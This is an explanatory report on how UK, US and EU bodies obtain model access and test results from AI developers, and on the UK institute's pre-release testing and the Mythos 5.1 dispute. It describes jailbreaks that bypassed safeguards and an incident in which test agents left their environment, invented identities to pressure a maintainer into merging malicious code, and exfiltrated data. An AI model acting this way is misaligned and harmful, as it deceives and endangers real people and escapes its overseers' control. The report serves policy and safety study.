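# How governments without subpoena power get technical information from AI developers

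## What an agency can ask for when it cannot compel an answer

Companies that develop advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, know far more about them than any government does. These developers test new models for dangerous abilities, keep the training records, watch how their own staff use the models, and decide how much of this to publish. Governments want the same information to make decisions that depend on it, such as whether to warn power companies about a new kind of cyberattack or whether the law needs to change. Since 2023 several governments have set up technical bodies to study advanced models, but most of these bodies cannot order a developer to hand over a model, a test result or a document.

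Compulsory power is legal authority to order a company to hand over documents or data, testify, or provide access, with a penalty for refusal. Subpoenas and regulators' statutory demands for information are two forms of it. Agencies that hold this power often get what they want just by asking, because the company knows they can compel an answer if it refuses. An agency without it has to give the company another reason to agree, and the company may later change its mind.

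Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the first government body of its kind, has no power to compel companies. It opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, found that AISI had built world-class technical capacity but still relied on companies' voluntary cooperation and had no connection to regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The group called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models for testing. Ministers had already partly promised this. ControlAI, a campaign group, points to pledges to make the companies' safety commitments mandatory and to put AISI on a statutory footing.

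The American counterpart, in the Commerce Department, was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when it was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It became CAISSI in autumn 2026. The department gives it the job of making voluntary agreements with developers and acting as industry's main contact in government. The OECD notes that AISI was the model for institutes in Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore. Most of these institutes test and advise but cannot compel developers to answer.

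### The kinds of information

Officials can ask for several kinds of evidence about a model. These differ mainly in how much officials must rely on the developer's judgment.

| Kind of information | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents, chiefly the system card that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and known risks | The developer's own account of the model's abilities and safeguards | Anything the developer chose to omit |
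| Unpublished test results | Scores, methods and failures in more detail, sometimes before release | Whether the tests were hard enough, or what other tests would have found |
| Ordinary access to the model | How the model responds, safeguards included, to tests of the agency's own design | Abilities that lie behind refusals and filters |
| A reduced-safeguard model, with some or all refusals and filters removed | The model's underlying ability at dangerous tasks | How well the safeguards on the public version hold |
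| Internal records, such as training data, reasoning traces and logs of internal use | How the model came by its abilities, and what the company lets it do | How the model will behave in situations that the records do not cover |

Ordinary access is what any paying customer has, usually through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. It is enough for many evaluations, which are structured tests of a model's abilities or safeguards, but it works badly for the most dangerous subjects. If a model refuses a question about nerve agents, the tester cannot tell whether the model is able to answer, and someone who later gets around the refusal may find that it is. This is why developers "frequently provide" CAISI with models that have reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI (NIST, 2026).

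An agency may also need access that no customer gets in order to test a model's safeguards. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI gave AISI and CAISI non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Government testers used them to find enciphered requests that got past the filters, and "universal jailbreaks", methods that defeat the safeguards across many different requests. The companies then fixed the weaknesses. A voluntary arrangement can therefore give an agency substantial access to a company's non-public systems. AISI also refers on its website to "privileged access" to developers' approaches and to access to models before their release.

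Internal records can show things that an agency cannot learn by talking to the model. Training data can show whether a model had already seen a test's questions. If it had, a high score is weak evidence of its ability. Reasoning traces, the text that many models produce while working through a problem, can show that a model recognised it was being tested. These traces are imperfect evidence because a model's written reasoning does not always match what drives its answer. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign organisation, argued to the European Commission that writing specific forms of access into the Commission's rules would directly help it detect large-scale risks.

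Records of internal use are the hardest of these for an outsider to replace. Developers now give their own models privileged work, including writing code for the next model, generating its training data and helping to evaluate it. A faulty or compromised model in that position could distort safety research or poison the training of its successor, and nothing in the public product need show it. Charnock and colleagues list what a developer could disclose:

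- the tasks it gives to these models, and how long they run without human steering
- the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews
- whether anyone has tried to get a model past the systems that monitor it
- how much computing power goes to internal use

A sharp rise in the last of these could be an early sign that a company is automating its own research, but the figures need interpretation. Charnock and colleagues concede that the standard tests of research ability are hard to run reliably and that the best models may already score near the top of the scale.

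### The tools, and why a developer might agree

An agency without compulsory power has five main tools. It can take confidential briefings from company staff about a model or an incident. It can sign an access agreement that lets its own experts test models, often before release (pre-deployment access). It can rely on an intermediary, usually a third-party evaluator independent of both company and state, to test the model or review the developer's evidence. It can attach conditions to purchases, grants or subsidised computing power. Or it can invite companies to report against a common set of promises or questions, as the White House did in 2023.

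All five depend on the developer's consent, and there are decent reasons to give it. One is that governments know things companies don't. When the UK government founded AISI, it said that only governments can run evaluations that bear on national security, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge. A company can ask its model about weapons but may have nobody with the clearance to judge whether the answer would work. CAISI's agreements allow for testing in classified settings, with evaluators from across the US government. In return, the developer gets a list of faults it could not have compiled alone.

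Public credit is another reason. A company that opens itself to outside testers looks more responsible than one that doesn't, and Charnock and colleagues expect some firms to compete for that reputation. But the credit comes from taking part, so a company can announce that a government institute tested its model whether the test lasted three months or three days, and whether or not the institute liked what it found.

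Governments are also large customers and can prefer suppliers who answer questions. Fear of government action gives developers another reason to cooperate. A developer that does so can argue that legislation is unnecessary, and it may hope for gentler treatment if officials are considering export controls or some other measure against it. How voluntary an agreement is therefore varies. A developer is under more pressure to sign while a legislature is drafting a bill than in a quiet year, even if the agency's formal powers are the same.

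Developers also have real reasons to refuse. Details of computing use can reveal a new model to competitors well before its release, and details of safeguards can help people who want to evade them. Charnock and colleagues think that developers can manage most of these risks by publishing summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties in confidence. They admit that confidentiality protects a company from its rivals and the press, but not from a regulator who dislikes what it reads. They answer that finding problems early helps the company. That seems right for a flaw that engineers can fix in a week, but it is much less convincing when the likely remedy is a delayed launch. In that case, a company has the most reason to withhold the information the government most needs.

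### When information is usable

An agency can receive a lot of material that it cannot use. It can apply four tests to tell which material is useful and which is only interesting.

An agency's request is more useful if it identifies the exact version of the model it concerns, because developers keep changing a model until release and often afterwards. Each saved version is called a checkpoint, and the one officials test may differ from the one the public gets. A finding about "the new model" is hard to use if nobody can say which checkpoint produced it.

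An agency can ask for information that it is able to check. The best check is to rerun the company's test on the same model. If that isn't possible, officials can inspect the underlying records or compare the company's claim with an outside evaluator's. A briefing that leaves no documents behind may be honest, but officials have to take the company's word for it.

Information is most useful when it arrives before the decision it bears on, whether that is the developer's decision about releasing a model or the government's decision about whether to buy, warn or legislate. Results that arrive a week after launch can still help with the next model.

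An agency's findings need to reach someone able to act on them. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that Britain falls short here, because AISI may learn that a model is dangerous but has no regulator to tell. In the United States, CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, made up of national-security experts from several agencies, which at least gives its findings a route to other parts of government.

The power to compel answers doesn't guarantee any of the four. It helps most with the second and third, because an agency that has it can insist on the underlying evidence and set a deadline.

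### Where governments can compel

For about a year, the United States government could compel AI companies to share technical information. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that invoked the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president authority over private industry for national defence. The order told AI companies to share vital information with the Commerce Department, including their safety test results. Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, reported in January 2024 that the administration was starting to implement this requirement. The companies had agreed on categories of tests but did not yet have to meet a common standard, which the government was still writing. Commerce could therefore demand results only from the tests each company had chosen to run, and would have struggled to compare them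 across companies. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the requirement. In 2026 a different executive order set up a pre-release review for models whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold.

California has gone further than Washington in writing duties into statute. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in 2025 and remains in force, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Developers must also assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of models and send the state quarterly summaries, although the law does not specify which facts about internal use the summaries must include. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment,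 describes the design as one in which companies choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies get the power to verify it. The report also says that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and that the government needs to receive enough information on serious incidents.

In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent, a model that acts on computers by itself, escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. California's AI safety law, SB 53, did not cover the incident, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. On 18 September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations by 16 November on mandatory independent verification and wider incident reporting. California has also passed two laws on AI auditors, but neither requires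 developers to undergo an audit. New York and Illinois have their own laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. The federal government may interfere with California's efforts. Moses notes that a Justice Department task force is targeting the state's AI laws.

The European Commission has the strongest powers of the three. Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, it can require a provider of a general-purpose model to supply documents and any further information it needs to judge compliance, and its request must state the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The office can also do this to investigate large-scale risks from the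 most advanced models. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's bulletin.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the "access" that the European Commission can demand. It covers a model's source code, its weights (the numbers produced in training that determine how the model behaves), the computers that host it, and everything that the company's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise, the developer could learn the questions and prepare its next model for them. In urgent cases, the Commission may keep a model off the European market before opening formal proceedings. The Commission can therefore demand the evidence, check it and act on it itself, which neither AISI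 nor CAISI can do.

These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The AI Office had tried the voluntary route with OpenAI and Anthropic first, and both had handed over documents after the summer's incidents, which also included an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). In November the Commission also asked how many incidents there had been, how the companies had changed their safety practices, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes those questions alongside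 an open letter from civil-society groups, which complained that the Act's most demanding duties still rest on companies' own declarations and urged the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

That capacity is small for now. McNeil (2026) put the new enforcement team at 38 people. Some lawyers also argue that the Act exempts research, which would leave testing before release outside the Commission's powers. If they are right, Europe can compel answers about models on the market but would need developers' consent to get information before release, when AISI and CAISI do much of their work. In early December the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported that formal investigations could open before the end of the month.

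## Testing before release in Britain: the AI Security Institute

AISI's access to unreleased models began with a meeting at 10 Downing Street in May 2023. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, invited the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and got each of them to agree that British officials could test new models before release, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). In June he announced that the companies had promised "early or priority access". The officials who had to arrange this did not know whether the phrase meant a copy of the model's weights on a secure government computer or only a link to a model running on the company's machines.

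The British government asked the companies for their models' weights. The companies refused to consider it, partly because the weights are their most valuable property and partly because other governments would then ask for the same. Officials dropped the request when it became clear that a chat interface was enough for the tests they planned, and they conceded privately that asking had been a mistake. TIME reported that they cared more about staying on good terms with the companies than about winning the dispute, because AISI could not do its job without access.

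Another problem with using a link was that a company could watch AISI's tests on its own machines. Unlike the European Commission today, AISI could not order companies to accept its terms, so the two sides compromised. The companies agreed not to log the tests or require individual testers to identify themselves.

The summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 brought in more governments and companies, including Meta, Microsoft and xAI, but produced no firmer promise. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from the summit, the participants agreed on the need to assess new models before and after deployment. No company promised to supply a particular model or meet a deadline. The statement also gave governments a growing role in external tests of models "developed within their countries", which was of limited use to Britain because most leading developers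 were American.

In February 2024 AISI announced that it had started pre-deployment testing (Politico, *Rishi bides his time on AI*, 2024). That spring Politico reported, citing four people close to the matter, that OpenAI and Meta had not given AISI access to their upcoming models. Anthropic had released Claude 3 in March without a British test beforehand, and only Google DeepMind had given AISI access. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected that companies could not go through separate procedures in every country, and said that Meta dealt mainly with the American institute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but very hard to carry out.

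In AISI's *Fourth progress report*, published in May, its chair, Ian Hogarth, wrote that the institute had tested a frontier model before deployment and had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies. This is compatible with the earlier account if the model came from Google DeepMind, and three people later told TIME that AISI had tested Google's Gemini Ultra before launch. Half a year after Bletchley, AISI had publicly reported one pre-release test.

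Access widened over the following months. Anthropic let AISI test a near-final version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024, and by November AISI had evaluated 16 models, according to Ilott and Leung's *Our First Year*. Most of those may already have been public, since TIME counted only "at least three" that AISI had tested before launch. In July 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that AISI received pre-deployment access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, as eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported. eWeek's list does not include Meta or xAI, which both attended Bletchley. AISI had also announced a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026 to evaluate high-risk capabilities and test safeguards.

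Money and staff explain part of this. When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the responsible government department employed one AI researcher. A year later AISI had more than 30 technical staff, and by May 2026 it had about 100 employees. Its government backing had grown from an initial £100 million to £360 million. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* puts the American institute's funding for 2026 at about $10 million. AISI pays most of its staff no more than £145,000. Many of them turned down far larger offers from AI companies, so a developer that gives AISI access gets work from people it would have liked to hire.

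### How a test runs

A test starts with a request that the developer can decline. The developer also decides when to give access and which checkpoint to supply, and these choices can affect the results a good deal. US AISI (now CAISI) and UK AISI (2024) jointly reported that the version of o1 OpenAI supplied in late 2024 lacked some of the public release's safeguards and had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers. The testers wrote extra code to help the model recover from errors, but warned that a version with better tool use might have scored higher.

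To measure a model's underlying ability, AISI needs a version with reduced safeguards, and in 2024 it did not always get one. A commentary on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, inferred from Anthropic's model card that AISI had received only shallow access. The card did not mention sharing Anthropic's internal techniques for getting the model to answer without refusing. Google DeepMind had already let outside testers turn down its safety filters. By 2026 AISI could routinely switch off developers' cyber filters because the companies treated it as a trusted partner.

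The testers then have what the joint reports call "a limited period of access", and they spend part of it fixing faults in their own test set-up. They first run a practice set of tasks, check the results for signs that the set-up is making the model perform worse than it could, and correct the prompts and software before running the full set. With o1, some faults remained after this stage, so the testers fixed them and ran everything again.

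AISI runs several kinds of tests. Automated benchmarks give a quick assessment by asking the model hundreds of questions. In red-teaming, specialists act as attackers over many exchanges with the model. In human uplift studies, which resemble clinical trials, some novices attempt a potentially harmful task with the model's help, and AISI measures whether the model makes them better at it. These studies come closest to answering the question officials care about, but they are hard to fit into a short period of access because they require recruiting volunteers.

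AISI tested cyber ability in 2024 mostly with "capture the flag" challenges, in which testers hide a random string, the flag, in a target system and the model has to break in and find it. The model works as an agent. A program describes the task and the available tools to the model, runs each command it proposes on an isolated computer, and returns the output, until the model finds the flag or runs out of steps. AISI had 47 of these challenges. Fifteen came from a public competition, and experts wrote the other 32 privately, which made it less likely that a model had seen the answers in training. Reviewers graded each challenge by the skill a person would need, as "technical non-expert", "apprentice" (one to three years of professional experience), "practitioner" or "expert". The model had ten attempts at each challenge, and AISI counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded.

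When a model failed, a tester sometimes gave it a hint or took over a step to find out how much human help it needed. On one of the hardest challenges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently found two of the three weaknesses in the target system but could not complete the central step, even with hints. This detail is more useful for a threat assessment than recording only that the model failed, because real attackers work alongside their tools.

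AISI and its American partner gave their initial findings to the developer before release but published their reports afterwards. The report on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared on 19 November 2024, four weeks after the model, and the report on o1 appeared 13 days after its model. AISI chose to leave its biology findings out of both. OpenAI's system card for o1 mentioned the government tests but not their results. Ilott and Leung, then AISI's director and chief technology officer, wrote that some results stay private because of sensitive material and that the tests are not "government safety certificates". TIME reported that AISI often does not disclose whether a company acted on its findings.

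### The joint tests of 2024

CAISI and AISI ran separate tests on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and compared each model with earlier models from both companies. The main scores come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
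|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI: apprentice-level cyber challenges solved | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| CAISI: 40 public cyber challenges solved | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| AISI: software engineering tasks | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| AISI: general reasoning tasks | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |
| CAISI: improving a machine-learning model (100% = best human result) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |

Officials could learn from this that neither model was a large advance in dangerous ability. The only clearly new result was that o1 solved three cryptography challenges that none of the comparison models could.

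The smaller differences mean very little. AISI had only 14 apprentice-level challenges in the Claude test, so the gap between 36 percent and 29 percent is five solved against four. In the o1 report a month later, the same Claude model scored 46 percent at that level, on 13 challenges. The model had not changed, so the ten-point rise did not reflect a change in its ability. The o1 report is also inconsistent about o1's apprentice-level score, which is 46 percent in its summary, level with Claude, but 36 percent in its results section and in the NIST summary.

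The results on safeguards were much clearer. AISI took an attack prompt it had developed for the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet and tried it unchanged on the new version. On a public set of harmful requests, the new model complied 77.8 percent of the time, and it complied with 97.8 percent of the requests at least once in five tries. A simple template raised a Claude agent's compliance with harmful multi-step tasks from 12.9 to 84.4 percent. AISI concluded that these safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Its staff had checked the scores by reading the graded answers, so the finding is solid for the version they tested. Neither institute could have made Anthropic fix the weakness before releasing the model.

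### Attacking safeguards and repairing them

In 2025 AISI put more effort into helping developers close such gaps. By then its team had better access, including to "non-public tooling and safeguard details", according to AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, which credits both OpenAI and Anthropic. During this work, the companies handed over their classifiers and the testers found universal jailbreaks.

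The strongest public example of results is AISI's testing of OpenAI's GPT-5. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that would have let users get help with developing biological weapons, and that OpenAI fixed all of them before release. If so, a government body with no legal powers led a company to change a product before the public could use it. However, OpenAI had no reason to keep the flaws, so both sides wanted the same thing.

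The repairs do not last, because each new model needs testing again. In 2026 AISI's red team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. In another session The New York Times watched the team use an algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it gave instructions for making anthrax. The team reports what it finds to the company, which tries to fix it and then reports back. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summed up two years of this work: safeguards were improving, but every system AISI had tested could still be bypassed in some way.

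### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to the model for safety testing, which gave Britain its own evidence in addition to Anthropic's briefings to officials. AISI published its first findings six days after the announcement, far faster than in 2024.

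By then, capture-the-flag challenges had become too easy to measure the best models' abilities well. Before April 2025 no model could complete AISI's expert-level challenges, but Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73 percent of the time. AISI had therefore built harder tests called cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must work its way through. The first, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

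Mythos Preview could not complete the second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* cautioned against reading much into this, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range and its skill with industrial systems was barely tested. The simulated networks also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the model's successes showed that it could attack small, weakly protected networks once someone had given it access. AISI could not say how it would perform against a well-defended one.

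Anthropic later supplied a newer checkpoint under the same model name. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this version completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. AISI's earlier statement that the model could not finish "Cooling Tower" was out of date within weeks. A government that receives only a pre-launch checkpoint would miss a change like this.

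AISI also estimates how long a task a model can complete on its own, measuring length by the time an expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat that trend too. The margin is unclear because AISI's set had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. It did this under a deliberately low limit on tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a figure.

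### What ten attempts can show

The Mythos results rest on ten attempts per range, few enough that luck matters. Suppose a model has a fixed probability *p* of completing a range and each attempt is independent of the others. The probability of exactly *k* successes in ten attempts is then

C(10, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(10 − *k*),

where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* attempts succeed. The 95 percent exact interval, also known as the Clopper–Pearson interval, contains the values of *p* that are reasonably compatible with the result. For 6 successes, its lower end is the value of *p* at which 6 or more successes would occur only 2.5 percent of the time, about 0.26. Its upper end is the value at which 6 or fewer would occur only 2.5 percent of the time, about 0.88.

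| Successes in 10 attempts | 95% exact interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 6 | about 26% to 88% |
| 3 | about 7% to 65% |
| 0 | 0% to about 31% |

The intervals for 3 and 6 successes overlap heavily, so the improvement on "The Last Ones" could be luck. If two equally able checkpoints had nine successes between them in twenty attempts, the split would be at least as uneven as 3 and 6 about 37 percent of the time. The first completions of "Cooling Tower" also suggest an improvement, and AISI is probably right that the newer checkpoint was stronger, but these results don't show by how much.

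A model could fail every test attempt and still be capable of the task. A model that succeeds one time in ten will fail ten times in a row about 35 percent of the time (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). At the same success rate, an attacker who can keep trying has about a 90 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 22 attempts. Testers would need 29 straight failures to rule out a one-in-ten success rate with 95 percent confidence, and 299 to rule out a one-in-a-hundred rate. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, so running that many is expensive.

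The calculation also assumes that the testers got the model to perform at its best, which they can rarely confirm in a short test. In 2024 AISI raised Claude's cyber scores by repairing a faulty software tool. In 2026 Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the token limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more tokens. The interval does not include this uncertainty. If a model takes over a simulated network, however, it is certainly able to do so, even if the set-up was poor. A short test therefore establishes a model's minimum ability more readily than its maximum. In 2024 AISI wrote that time constraints prevented it from assessing "the ceiling of capabilities" for o1.

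A successful test can also overstate a model's ability, because the model may have seen a public challenge's solution in training. In 2024, AISI found that models scored slightly lower on its private challenges than on public ones, though it had too few tasks to be sure why. An official can rely on a finding that a model completed a particular attack on an undefended network. Ten failed attempts are much weaker evidence that the model cannot do it, yet a decision to allow a release would have to rest on evidence of that kind.

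### The incident of July 2026

Testing a model's full ability means removing its usual restraints, and in July 2026 AISI failed to contain the effects. It was comparing two cyber ranges in 122 runs with seven models, with the developers' cyber filters switched off and internet access deliberately left open. In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

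In the worst sequence, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press a human maintainer to approve the code, and the maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm, but admitted that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant. On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert.

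AISI's *Incident Report* attributes much of this to AISI's own choices. AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with weaker models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Nobody was monitoring the runs live. An error in some of the tasks led the agent to act as if it could succeed only by going outside the test, though in other runs it misbehaved even when it had everything it needed. AISI had also never told the agents to leave real people alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction.

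Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, about one in five, contained such actions. This share cannot be treated as the rate at which the model behaves this way, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts online, and later agents found and used them. AISI was also unsure how far the agents believed they were acting in the real world.

AISI lost some testing time after the incident because it stopped all related evaluations and cut off its own staff's access to the most capable models. It also had to notify the affected parties, including GitHub, which hosted the project, and it planned an outside review by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models. AISI promised tighter network controls, live monitoring and checks that every task has a legitimate solution. These measures should make the tests safer, but network controls also remove some of the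 realism that made the tests informative. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second testing organisation disclosed similar behaviour on the same day in August.

### What the government did with the findings

AISI's work reaches the rest of government most visibly through the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on computer security. AISI tracks how quickly AI's cyber abilities are improving so that government can prepare, and the NCSC turns the findings into advice. After the Mythos tests, the two advised companies to update software promptly, control access, keep proper logs and use the NCSC's Cyber Essentials scheme. The NCSC also published guidance on using AI to find weaknesses before attackers do. The test results mainly made this advice more urgent, since most of it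 would have been sensible whether Mythos Preview had succeeded three times in ten or never.

AISI shares some of its findings privately with security agencies, and outsiders cannot judge what those agencies do with them. Its researchers do not receive information about how developers train their top models, according to The New York Times, so they can report what a model did in a test but often have to guess why.

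Ministers used the findings more to defend the voluntary system than to replace it. In November 2024 Ilott and Leung called a statutory footing for AISI "a critical step" towards the power and independence it needed. In his evidence to Parliament on 8 July 2026, three weeks before the testing incident came to light, Narayan pointed to the access AISI already had and declined to rule out legislation. eWeek reported that by early August the government had still not announced any testing requirement. AISI's access therefore still depended on each developer's consent, which Anthropic later withheld for Claude Mythos 5.1.

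## When a developer said no: Claude Mythos 5.1 and the British government

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5.1 went to the general public. Claude Mythos 5.1, which lets vetted researchers do cybersecurity and biology work that Fable 5.1 blocks, went only to a set of American organisations. *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, published by The Next Web, summarises a Financial Times report that Anthropic did not let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release, although it gave comparable American organisations access.

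This was Anthropic's first known refusal since it and AISI began working together regularly. Press reports called it the first time Anthropic had bypassed AISI, but Anthropic had also released Claude 3 without a British test in March 2024. Ticong (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that AISI lost the period before launch when a developer can still change a model's safeguards. AISI also lost the chance to check Anthropic's report that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30 percent of simulated runs, against roughly 80 percent for its predecessor, Mythos 5. AISI had caught Mythos 5 acting against real people only five weeks earlier, so it was well placed to judge whether the new model was better.

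Anthropic has not publicly explained the decision. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) quotes the closest thing to a stated position, a sentence from the company's launch post. In it, Anthropic wrote that the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the American government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad "as quickly as possible". The sentence is about who may use the model and does not mention testing before release. Anthropic had let AISI test Mythos 5 even though that model was also restricted to selected American organisations.

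The British government avoided criticising the company. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said that AISI continued to work closely with its partners, "including Anthropic", and that only the previous week it had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, ahead of its release (IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

### What Washington had asked for

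The Financial Times reported that British officials suspected Anthropic of deferring to the Trump administration and feared that other American developers would do the same. The evidence for this suspicion was circumstantial at the time. In June the US Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of its newest models. In August CNBC reported that the administration was deciding which organisations could join Anthropic's and OpenAI's restricted-access programmes. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* says that the White House called participation voluntary but CNBC's sources disagreed.

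On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the American government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior American official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute had not had access to Anthropic's model.

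The request and the missing access are well established, but nobody has established that the request caused the missing access. Politico's report came more than three weeks after the release of Mythos 5.1, and the date of the request is not public. Butcher (2026) writes in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that a White House order in September prompted Anthropic's decision, but Anthropic had already released the model on September 1. Pressure from Washington is still the most likely explanation. Politico said only that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to the request so far.

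AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, which is hard to reconcile with the official's claim of a policy covering every model. OpenAI rates Astra's cyber capability as "critical" and released it two days after Mythos 5.1. The American review of Astra may have finished in time, or the policy may have been newer than the official implied. The July incident may also explain the refusal, because Anthropic had paused some external cyber evaluations after its models reached real systems during tests. Neither Anthropic nor AISI has given that as the reason, and it would not explain why American organisations received the model.

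### Whether access came back

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request, so developers could again share unreleased models with AISI. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately reply when Reuters asked about this, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The interruption lasted at least 40 days if counted from the release of Mythos 5.1.

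A company that has permission to share a model does not have to share it. By early December there was no public sign that AISI had tested Mythos 5.1 or its successors.

| Model | Release in 2026 | AISI's access before release |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Tested, according to the Cabinet Office |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | White House reportedly asked both companies to wait for the American review |
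| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Nothing made public |

The lack of published results is weak evidence, because AISI keeps some of its findings private. The September models are stronger evidence. When the Mythos 5.1 story broke, The Next Web suggested that the refusal would look like an exception if Anthropic's next model reached AISI in time. That model was Opus 5.5, and Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted it as the second in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit. OpenAI, which had looked like the cooperative company three weeks earlier, now faced the same request.

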